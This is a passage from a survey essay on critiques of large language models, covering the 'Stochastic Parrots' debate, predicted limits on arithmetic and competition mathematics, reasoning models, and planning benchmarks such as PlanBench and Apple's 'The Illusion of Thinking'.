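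This objection has fared worst, at least on a practical reading of "understanding". The systems that grew out of this research translate, hold long conversations, write most of the code at leading laboratories and have proved open mathematical conjectures. The approaches that Bender and colleagues wanted to protect have produced nothing comparable. Bender and colleagues can fairly answer that those approaches never got comparable funding, so nobody can know how they would have done with it. They can also say that none of these abilities amounts to understanding in their sense, but on that reading the objection gives funders little guidance on what to support.

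### Text that nobody meant

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that fluent text is dangerous because readers assume it comes from someone who is accountable for it. Its examples included services that write term papers, and extremists who could fill a message board with invented supporters so that a recruit feels surrounded by like-minded people. It also described a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. When a mistranslation is fluent, a reader who can't read the original has no reason to suspect an error.

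Many users have since trusted fluent text that was false. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court cases in which someone had submitted material invented by AI, often citations of cases that don't exist. Lawyers are trained to check citations, so other users probably miss such errors more often.

The most serious cases involve attachment. Families of several teenagers who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. OpenAI denied responsibility in the best-known case against it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that a similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, each share is about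 1.2 million people. These estimates don't show that the chatbot caused the distress, and it may have helped some of those users.

The paper did not quite predict people's attachment to chatbots. It mostly describes readers who mistake synthetic text for a person's words, whereas people who grow attached to a chatbot generally know that it is a machine, so labeling it "AI" won't prevent the harm. The conclusion came closer, with the warning that looks best in hindsight. It said that applications designed to mimic humans believably "bring risk of extreme harms" and called such work a bright line in AI ethics.

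### What the paper recommended

Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to weigh the financial cost and environmental impact before starting a project, report the energy used, and count efficiency as well as accuracy when judging results, but they did not call for a ban on large models. They suggested "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. They also recommended design methods that begin by identifying the people a system will affect, including those who never use it.

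"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" considered what people might lose if the field took its advice. Larger models had improved speech recognition, which provides captions for deaf people. The paper proposed looking first for other ways to improve captions and, if large models proved essential, limiting misuse with regulation or with watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that mark text as synthetic. Google has since added watermarks to Gemini's text, but watermarks identify only the output of developers who choose to add them.

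By September 2022, Bender's own verdict was mostly negative. On her slides, she answered "No" to whether development had slowed and "Of course not" to whether companies had reduced the hype. Her answer on documentation and public awareness of the risks was "Yes, but…".

### Whether size was the problem

Yoav Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with most of the paper but objected to its focus on model size, as in its subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" He argued that none of the concerns was really about size, since a small model can also waste energy, learn from bad data and repeat slurs. He feared that readers would conclude that small models were safe.

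The emissions table supports him on energy. GShard had three and a half times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used about a fiftieth of the electricity, because it activates only a small part of its network for each token. The comparison is imperfect because the two models were built for different tasks, but it shows that parameter count is a poor guide to energy use.

Goldberg went too far on the other concerns. Bender and colleagues cited evidence that attackers could extract personal information more easily from larger models. Documentation also gets harder as data grows. Gebru replied that she counted data size as part of model size, and Goldberg answered that the paper still showed only that size isn't enough, not that it is bad. The risk from fluent text also depends on scale, at least historically, since few people would have trusted or confided in GPT-2. A commenter on Goldberg's post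 added that a huge model's inner workings are harder to study than a tiny one's.

Goldberg's second complaint was political. He read the paper as saying that a model should reflect the world as its authors want it to be, and he thought a model of language as people actually use it was at least as legitimate. A model trained on text without slurs can't recognise them, so it would be poor at filtering abuse and useless to a historian studying prejudice. Other commenters replied that the paper lists what may go wrong if someone publishes a model's output, and doesn't say how every model should behave. Developers have mostly settled on a position close to his. They pretrain on broad data, then use fine-tuning and filters to restrict the product's output.

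### The phrase in 2026

The phrase soon spread beyond the paper. Tyson recalls in *LLM?* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The joke implies that people may also work by prediction, but it doesn't address the paper's claim that people have something to communicate. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* set Bender against Sébastien Bubeck, lead author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. By then many people used "parrot" as an insult, or as a prediction that the models would never do anything new.

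Bender says she meant it as neither, and wanted to give people outside the field a vivid picture of how the systems work. She now objects more to the rival term, "AI". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it has never named a coherent set of technologies, and that lumping together protein folding, chess and chatbots is part of a sales pitch. Bender and Nanna Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing systems by what people use them to do. Gebru emphasizes power. She told Gil Duran (2026), in the interview *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that "magical machine gods don't exist" and that talk of superintelligence serves companies seeking defence contracts and investors.

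The case against the phrase "stochastic parrots" is that developers no longer train these systems only to predict text. "Haphazardly stitching" poorly describes a system that writes a program, runs it, reads the error and fixes it. The claim that the text rests on no model of the world was doubtful even for pure text predictors, since Othello-GPT chose its moves using an internal representation of the board.

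Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, defends much of the definition in a line-by-line reading. He argues that it concerns what the text is grounded in, which is how people write rather than the state of the world. He says that even a model that checks a live timetable only receives more text. This argument seems weak, because a passenger who reads the timetable also receives only text and still learns when the train leaves. Salvaggio has trouble with the claim that the text rests on no model of the reader, since companies use human ratings to fit the text to an imagined reader. In Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, he proposed "stochastic flocks" instead of "parrot" for systems made of several agents.

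In a footnote, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) proposes a test that is more useful than its metaphor. It distinguishes communicative intent from mere control over a model's output by asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but the tribunal held the airline responsible.

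## Arithmetic and mathematics as predicted limits

Arithmetic was a natural test of the limits of text prediction because every sum has one right answer, the same method works for numbers of any length, and graders can mark the answers without first defining understanding. Competition mathematics seemed even further out of reach. In 2021 two groups of researchers estimated how large a language model would have to be to do well on school and competition problems, and both concluded that it would be too large for anyone to build.

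### GPT-3's sums

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten kinds of arithmetic question, with 2,000 random examples of each. With some solved questions in the prompt, it got these shares right:

| Length of numbers | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Up to two digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Up to three digits | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| Up to four digits | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| Up to five digits | 9–10% | 9–10% |

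The largest GPT-3 model got 29% of two-digit multiplications right, and 21% of questions like 9 × (7 + 5). The version with 13 billion parameters got only half of the two-digit sums right and under 10% of everything else. People later cited this jump in arguments about whether abilities appear suddenly.

Critics took the drop in accuracy on longer numbers as a sign of memorisation. Someone who knows how to carry can add longer numbers with only a few more mistakes. If GPT-3 had the same accuracy per digit at every length, its 80% on three-digit addition would imply about 93% per digit, and therefore about 69% on five-digit addition. Accuracy based on memorised sums would fall much faster, because there are 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100 but 10 billion pairs below 100,000, so even a huge collection of text contains almost none of the longer sums.

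To check whether GPT-3 had memorized its arithmetic answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit test problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is an error in calculation rather than recall. These findings are good evidence that GPT-3 had not memorized a literal table of three-digit sums.

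The fall-off may also have come from how models split up numbers. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, points out that a model's fixed vocabulary cuts large numbers into unpredictable chunks, so the digits of two long numbers may not line up. In *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023), researchers fine-tuned the much smaller GPT-2 on numbers split into separate digits. It did well on the four- and five-digit sums that GPT-3 had failed, but still struggled with multiplication.

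### How often a number appears in the training text

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked for a subtler effect than copying. Outsiders couldn't search GPT-3's training data, so they used three models that had trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. The largest was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. They counted how often each whole number appears in the Pile, then asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. Their measure was the difference in accuracy between the tenth of first numbers that are most common in the text and the tenth that are least common:

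$$\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{top 10\%}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{bottom 10\%}}$$

With two solved questions in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 points higher for the most common numbers in its training data, the Pile, than for the rarest, so it got at most 22% right for the rarest. For addition it scored 88%, with a gap of 17 points. It did over 20 points better when multiplying by 24 than by 23. Even the "rare" numbers appear in the Pile on the order of a million times. The gap vanished for converting decades into years, which only requires adding a zero, and which GPT-J eventually got right every time.

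Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that had learned to multiply would be about as accurate with 23 as with 24. They also thought OpenAI's check, which searched for exact copies of a sum, was too narrow, because the frequency of a single number was enough to predict accuracy.

"Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning" found that GPT-J was more accurate at arithmetic with numbers that were common in its training data, but did not claim to have shown a cause. Another possible explanation is that small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply. A frequency effect also doesn't prove memorisation, since people who know their twelve times table best can still work out 17 × 18. But GPT-J mostly couldn't multiply less common numbers, so the criticism that it relied on memorisation seems right about its multiplication. Its addition looks much more like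 a general skill that had improved with practice.

Later models do simple sums almost perfectly with no training beyond pretraining. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores of 98.5% to 100% on simple addition and subtraction for four models, the smallest of which has a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters. The study also found separate pathways inside the networks for each digit position, which is closer to adding in columns than to looking up answers. But *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found that Gemma-2-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, had not learned one general rule for addition.

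### Two extrapolations

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high school competitions. One of the easier problems is to find how many different pairs Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles (the answer is 7). A program checks only the final answer. The researchers gave a few university students an hour to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator. A student who didn't like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%, losing points only through arithmetic slips.

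The best model, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 6.9% after training on millions of mathematics exercises and then on MATH itself. A model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained the same way, scored 5.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that accuracy would keep rising by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and asked how many parameters would give 40%.

Their figure is easy to reconstruct. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion is a factor of 15, or 1.18 tenfold increases, and it added 1.5 points. That is about 1.28 points per tenfold increase, so for a model with N parameters

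$$\text{accuracy} \approx 6.9 + 1.28 \,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{N}{1.5 \times 10^{9}}\right)$$

Reaching 40% would take another 33.1 points. At 1.28 points per tenfold increase in parameters, the model would need about 26 more such increases, or roughly 10³⁵ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and concluded that progress would need "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community".

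The exact number means very little, because it extrapolates across 26 orders of magnitude from data that cover just over one. But a somewhat steeper line would still predict an absurdly large model, so the conclusion was sound if the trend was a straight line and the method stayed the same.

The other estimate came from OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and that a bright middle school student should be able to solve. In one, 16 people equally share four batches of two dozen cookies, and the task is to find how many each person eats. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes, let them use a calculator, and drew the same kind of line through the results. The line reached 80% of problems solved at 10¹⁶ parameters,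 about 57,000 times the size of GPT-3.

Unlike many critics of the period, both groups made numerical estimates that later results could contradict. Both also treated the estimates as a reason to look for better methods, and Cobbe and colleagues already had one. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second network, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. The system then gave the answer that the verifier rated highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times bigger.

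### Written-out steps and voting

A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. If it has to give the answer at once, all the work must fit into that calculation. If it writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call chain-of-thought, it can do more calculation and read its earlier results back from the text.

Writing out the steps before answering helped some models and hurt others. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters fell from 20.6% to 5.2% on GSM8K when they trained it to answer without steps. On the harder MATH problems, Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier found that their best GPT-2 model dropped from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote a full solution first. They suspected that early mistakes led to errors in the rest of the solution, and predicted that writing solutions would start to help once models made fewer mistakes.

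That prediction came true within a year. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight problems with written-out reasoning into the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, PaLM scored about 57% on GSM8K, beating GPT-3 with a verifier. They reported that the method worked only in sufficiently large models.

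Two months later, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) added voting. The model solved each problem many times, with some randomness, and the most common final answer was used. Mistakes can lead to many different answers, so correct solutions are more likely to agree with each other. With 40 attempts per problem, PaLM rose to 74% on GSM8K. Neither step changed the model's parameters, and together they got most of the way to the score that was supposed to need a model 57,000 times the size of GPT-3.

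Model size alone turned out to be a poor predictor of whether a model would reach 80%. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters, nearly eight million times smaller than the extrapolated size, that reached 81.5% with the help of a verifier. The comparison overstates the ability of small models, though, because GPT-3.5, a far larger model, generated the training problems and their solutions. The solutions were also short Python programs, so the computer did the arithmetic.

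### Minerva and the forecasters

Hendrycks and colleagues had also found a strong hint that the training text mattered. Their 23 gigabytes of exercises had let a model with 0.1 billion parameters match a version of GPT-3 that was 130 times bigger. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, did something similar on a much larger scale. They took PaLM and trained it further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, 38.5 billion tokens in all, taking care to keep the formulas that ordinary cleaning strips out. They called the result Minerva. These are its scores on MATH, with written-out steps and no calculator:

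| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" extrapolated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on the MATH benchmark. Minerva passed 40% with 62 billion parameters, using majority voting over sampled answers. The largest version of Minerva also scored 78.5% on GSM8K with voting, though PaLM, the model it was built on, had already achieved most of that score.

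In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best MATH score on June 30 of each of the next four years. They predicted 12.7% for 2022 and about 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high and wrote that his own range might not have reached 50%. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on June 30, 2022, the date of the first forecast, and it was far out in the tail of the forecasters' distribution. Steinhardt later recalled someone telling his group that MATH was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do.

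The forecasters had at least rejected a straight-line extrapolation, which would have put 52% even further out of reach than 40%. They correctly expected methods to improve but misjudged how soon. Steinhardt then made his own forecast for June 2023, and the best score, 69.6% from a fine-tuned GPT-4, was near the middle of his range.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Minerva learned from solutions that people had written. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because a program can check the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues had used correct answers to train a verifier that chose between solutions, while reinforcement learning uses correct answers to train the model that writes the solutions.

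OpenAI announced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. It scored 94.8% on MATH, compared with 60.3% for the earlier GPT-4o. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had asked forecasters to predict the best result before 2025, and the question closed at the same 94.8%. By then, researchers had mostly moved to harder tests such as the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American Olympiad team. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems, and o1 solved 74%.

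OpenAI didn't disclose o1's size, so that comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of size. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a cleaner comparison in January 2025. It applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without changing the parameter count or using worked solutions from people at this stage. The model's score on the same AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 71%, and to 86.7% with voting. During training, its answers grew longer and it began to go back and check its work, which nobody had shown it how to do at that stage.

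A checker that looks only at the final answer can accept faulty reasoning that reaches the right number, as Cobbe and colleagues noted. Their system, which used a neural network as its verifier, did worse with more than about 400 candidate solutions because the verifier mistakenly rated some of them highly. An exact comparison of answers is less prone to such errors, but it still rewards a lucky guess. For research mathematics, where the argument matters more than the answer, developers needed stricter checks, including formal proof checkers, which are symbolic programs.

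### Mathematics in late 2026

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though both failed the hardest of its six problems. A year later, several AI systems got perfect scores. The best models of that spring were still making mistakes on a wider range of Olympiad problems. On *MathNet* (2026), a collection of 30,676 problems from 47 countries, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% and GPT-5 scored 69.3%.

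Open problems are a stronger test, since they rule out leaked answers. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes so far had come from the questions left by one twentieth-century mathematician, Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October, it released 372 results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that a single AI agent had produced almost every one from a single prompt.

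Some of that work contained errors. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts and revised 14 more within a day, and that mathematicians had barely begun to assess the rest.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) gives its length as more than 250,000 pages. It may be a long time before anyone understands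 why the proof works, but that is no reason to doubt that it is correct.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as solved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians had solved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Some of the solutions came from AI systems alone and others from people who relied heavily on them.

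Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a fast search through many candidates can sometimes do. The systems still do some things less well, and in November Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch, *Transformation*, described a race to find high-ranking curves as showing AI's current limits.

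### Altered problems and long multiplication

Tests that alter familiar problems revived the memorisation objection. The 2023 survey *Language Model Behavior* reported that small changes in wording could cause a model to make mistakes, even when they didn't change the solution, and that GPT-3 did worse when a problem contained irrelevant facts.

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple systematically tested how models handle irrelevant remarks added to GSM8K math problems. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but several models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Such remarks lowered the weakest models' scores by about 65 points and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by about 17.

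This is a real failure, but it is less clear what kind of failure it is. School problems rarely include a number that the solver should ignore, so training on them may teach a model to use every number. Children make the same mistake. In a well-known French study from 1979, most of the pupils who were told how many sheep and goats were on a boat, and then asked the captain's age, combined the numbers to get an answer.

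Hugh Zhang and colleagues checked for memorisation more directly by writing about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on these than on GSM8K, while the leading models of 2024 scored almost the same on both. In early 2025, however, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues edited difficult MATH problems so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the edited problems, partly because it sometimes used the old method anyway. The edited problems were also harder, so not all of the drop reflects memorisation.

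Long multiplication remained difficult for longer. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and argued that small errors compound as the number of steps grows. Reasoning models could multiply longer numbers, but still only up to a limit. In informal tests by the computer scientist Yuntian Deng, GPT-4o struggled beyond four digits by four, o1 managed about nine by nine, and o3-mini, released in January 2025, managed about thirteen by thirteen.

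Dziri's explanation fits this pattern well. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 single-digit products, before any addition. A solver with a 99.9% chance of getting each product right will get all 400 right only 67% of the time, while one with a 99.99% chance will do so 96% of the time. There will always be some length at which a model without tools usually fails, as there is for a person with a pencil. But the limit moved from three digits to thirteen in two years, so it is hard to describe as the absence of an ability.

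None of these tests used models from 2026, so they can't show how much of either weakness remains. Long multiplication matters less in practice than it did, because a chatbot that can run a program can use one to multiply. The weakness shown by the kiwi problem is more important, since real questions often contain irrelevant facts and a calculator can't remove them.

### Scale or method

PaLM with 8 billion parameters scored 1.5% on MATH, and Minerva with 540 billion parameters and voting scored 50.3%. Enlarging PaLM first adds 7 points, and voting and training on mathematical text then add more than 40. Adding the voting and training to the small model first raises its score to 25.4%, and enlarging it then adds another 25 points. Scale therefore accounts for roughly a seventh to a half of the gain, depending on the order in which the changes are counted.

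Scale and step-by-step reasoning seem to multiply each other's effects. Written-out steps hurt a GPT-2 model and helped PaLM. DeepSeek found something similar with reinforcement learning, which brought a model with 32 billion parameters to 47% on the AIME and a much larger one to 71%. Training the smaller model instead on solutions written by a larger model brought it to about 73%, so a small model can become very capable if a larger one already exists to produce its training data.

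Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that bigger models alone would not solve MATH with the methods of 2021. They concluded that the field would need "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs", but it is debatable whether the changes that followed count as breakthroughs. Letting a model show its working, taking a vote among its answers and rewarding correct ones are all simple ideas that did not change the network's basic design. Critics who expected mathematics to require a different kind of machine got less support from the outcome than those who only doubted that pretraining would be enough.

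## Planning and abstraction puzzles built to resist memorisation

It is hard to use mathematics to test whether a model reasons or remembers, because the web holds so many worked solutions. Two critics built tests from puzzles they thought nobody could solve from memory, and both expected scaled-up language models to fail them. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his students used planning problems, which a program can generate in unlimited numbers. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, drew coloured grid puzzles by hand and gave each one its own rule.

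### Stacking blocks

A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of legal actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which change the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

In Blocksworld, the classic example, a hand moves blocks and can hold only one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table or from on top of another block, and it can place the block it holds on the table or on another block. It can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it.

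Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them on the table. The goal is to have blue on yellow and yellow on red. Putting yellow on red first leaves blue stuck under both. Putting blue on yellow first doesn't work either, because blue has to come off before yellow can move. The shortest plan takes six actions: lift red off blue, put it down, pick up yellow, stack it on red, pick up blue, and stack it on yellow. AI researchers have used this arrangement since the 1970s to show why pursuing one goal at a time isn't enough.

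*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned such problems into a benchmark for language models. Each prompt gave the rules in plain English, then a solved example, then a new problem. A program checked every step of the answer, which avoided the arguments about grading that followed the cranberry juice test.

The group's *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) gives these results for GPT-3 and for a version fine-tuned to follow instructions:

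| Task | GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a valid plan | 1% | 6.8% |
| Find the cheapest plan | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Reuse the first part of the example plan | 0% | 17% |
| Solve the example again with its goals in another order | 76.6% | 77.8% |

The last task only required copying the plan in the prompt, and it was by far the easiest for both models. Neither model solved any problem with five blocks, the most in the test. The researchers gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 of them (78%) found a valid plan. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems raised its score only to about 20%.

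### Disguised names

GPT-4 did much better, solving about a third of the problems. Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether it was planning or recalling text about blocks by changing the words but keeping the rules. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists the substitutions. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", "put down" became "succumb" and "stack" became "overcome". A block on top of another became an object that "craves" another object.

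A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions, because it treats the names as arbitrary labels. GPT-4's correct plans fell from 206 out of 600 to 26 with a solved example in the prompt, and from 210 to 1 without one. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was relying on patterns in familiar text, and Kambhampati later called this "approximate retrieval".

GPT-4 did no better when random strings replaced names such as "attack" and "feast", solving 12 of the 600 problems, which suggests that the misleading meanings of those words did not cause its failures. It solved only about 10% when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised words back, though it was good at translation and could solve a third of the ordinary problems. This suggests that it could not reliably combine translation and planning.

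The drop is less clear evidence that GPT-4 was retrieving whole plans. It may have been using general knowledge about physical objects, such as the need to clear the top of a pile first, which the disguise makes hard to apply. People also reason worse without a familiar setting. In a well-known experiment on logical rules, few people solve the version with letters and numbers, but most solve the same problem when it is about under-age drinking. The 50 volunteers saw only ordinary blocks, so their 78% is not a baseline for the disguised version.

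### Kambhampati's position

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models could neither plan nor check plans by themselves. Their theoretical argument was that a system with a fixed amount of calculation per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Having models write out their steps had eased that limit in mathematics, but the group had found that it helped little with planning.

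Kambhampati and colleagues also thought that people confused knowing what a plan usually contains with being able to fit its steps together so that none undoes another. A model that has read thousands of wedding plans can write a plausible new one, but nobody notices that its steps conflict until someone tries to carry it out.

Many researchers hoped that a model could correct its own mistakes, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Kambhampati's group tested this on graph colouring, where the solver must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and then produced a wrong one.

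"LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks" proposed a loop in which the model suggests a plan, outside programs check it and report the errors, and the model tries again. Any plan that passes is correct if the checkers are, though the loop may never find one. This method solved 82% of a sample of Blocksworld problems. The proposal therefore gave language models a larger role in planning than the slogan "LLMs can't plan" suggests.

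Within a few months, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it in its first week. The table gives each model's better result from prompts with and without a solved example:

| System | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 63% | 3.5% | not reported |
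| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% |
| Fast Downward, a conventional planner | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Valmeekam and colleagues called this a "quantum improvement" and wrote that o1 seemed fundamentally different from earlier language models. They conceded that it might be an approximate reasoner rather than just an approximate retriever.

"LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?" still raised other objections. o1-preview solved only 24% of ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks. When the goal was impossible, it identified the problem as unsolvable 27% of the time and offered an impossible plan 54% of the time. It cost about 42 cents a problem, compared with under 2 cents for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, took a quarter of a second on a personal computer and guaranteed its answers.

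### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a team at Apple made a stronger claim in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. Mirzadeh had also led the study with the undersized kiwis.

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
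- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** ferry n actors and their n agents across a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks, as in Kambhampati's tests.

The models had no tools and could write up to about 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked each move. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to around zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail at eight, which take 255.

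Two other results seemed worse for the models. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help, even though they then only had to follow instructions. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

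The most widely shared reply was Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus. Its best point was that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat have no solution, yet the simulator counted every answer to them as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later re-test, confirmed this.

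Lawsen also argued that the answers to the larger Hanoi puzzles were too long to write out. At about 10 tokens a move, listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which would not fit in the model's output. A model asked instead for a short program that prints the moves could handle 15 disks, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The Decoder reported a similar argument from Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR. Chan thought that writing less on huge puzzles showed good judgement, and asked why anyone would assess a model without the tools that ordinary chatbots have.

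But the output limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the answer needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen's first version put the limit at around seven disks by assuming that models must write out every intermediate list of moves. In the second version, Lawsen withdrew that assumption and accepted that the collapse came well before the limit, but maintained that models were choosing to stop early. Lawsen later said the paper was a joke and contained many errors. Its point about the impossible puzzles was still correct.

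Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper that November. They dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining that the latter need a boat that holds four, which changes the puzzle. They kept the main claim because models were already failing River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In a typical failure on Hanoi with eight disks, the first illegal move came at around move 40, long before the model reached any limit on output length.

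Marcus conceded even less in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, calling the output limit a "partial truth" that the Apple team should have addressed and pointing to the failures at eight disks. Marcus counted the success with programs as a win for symbolic AI, since code is symbolic, and wrote in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that Apple's conclusion still looked basically correct.

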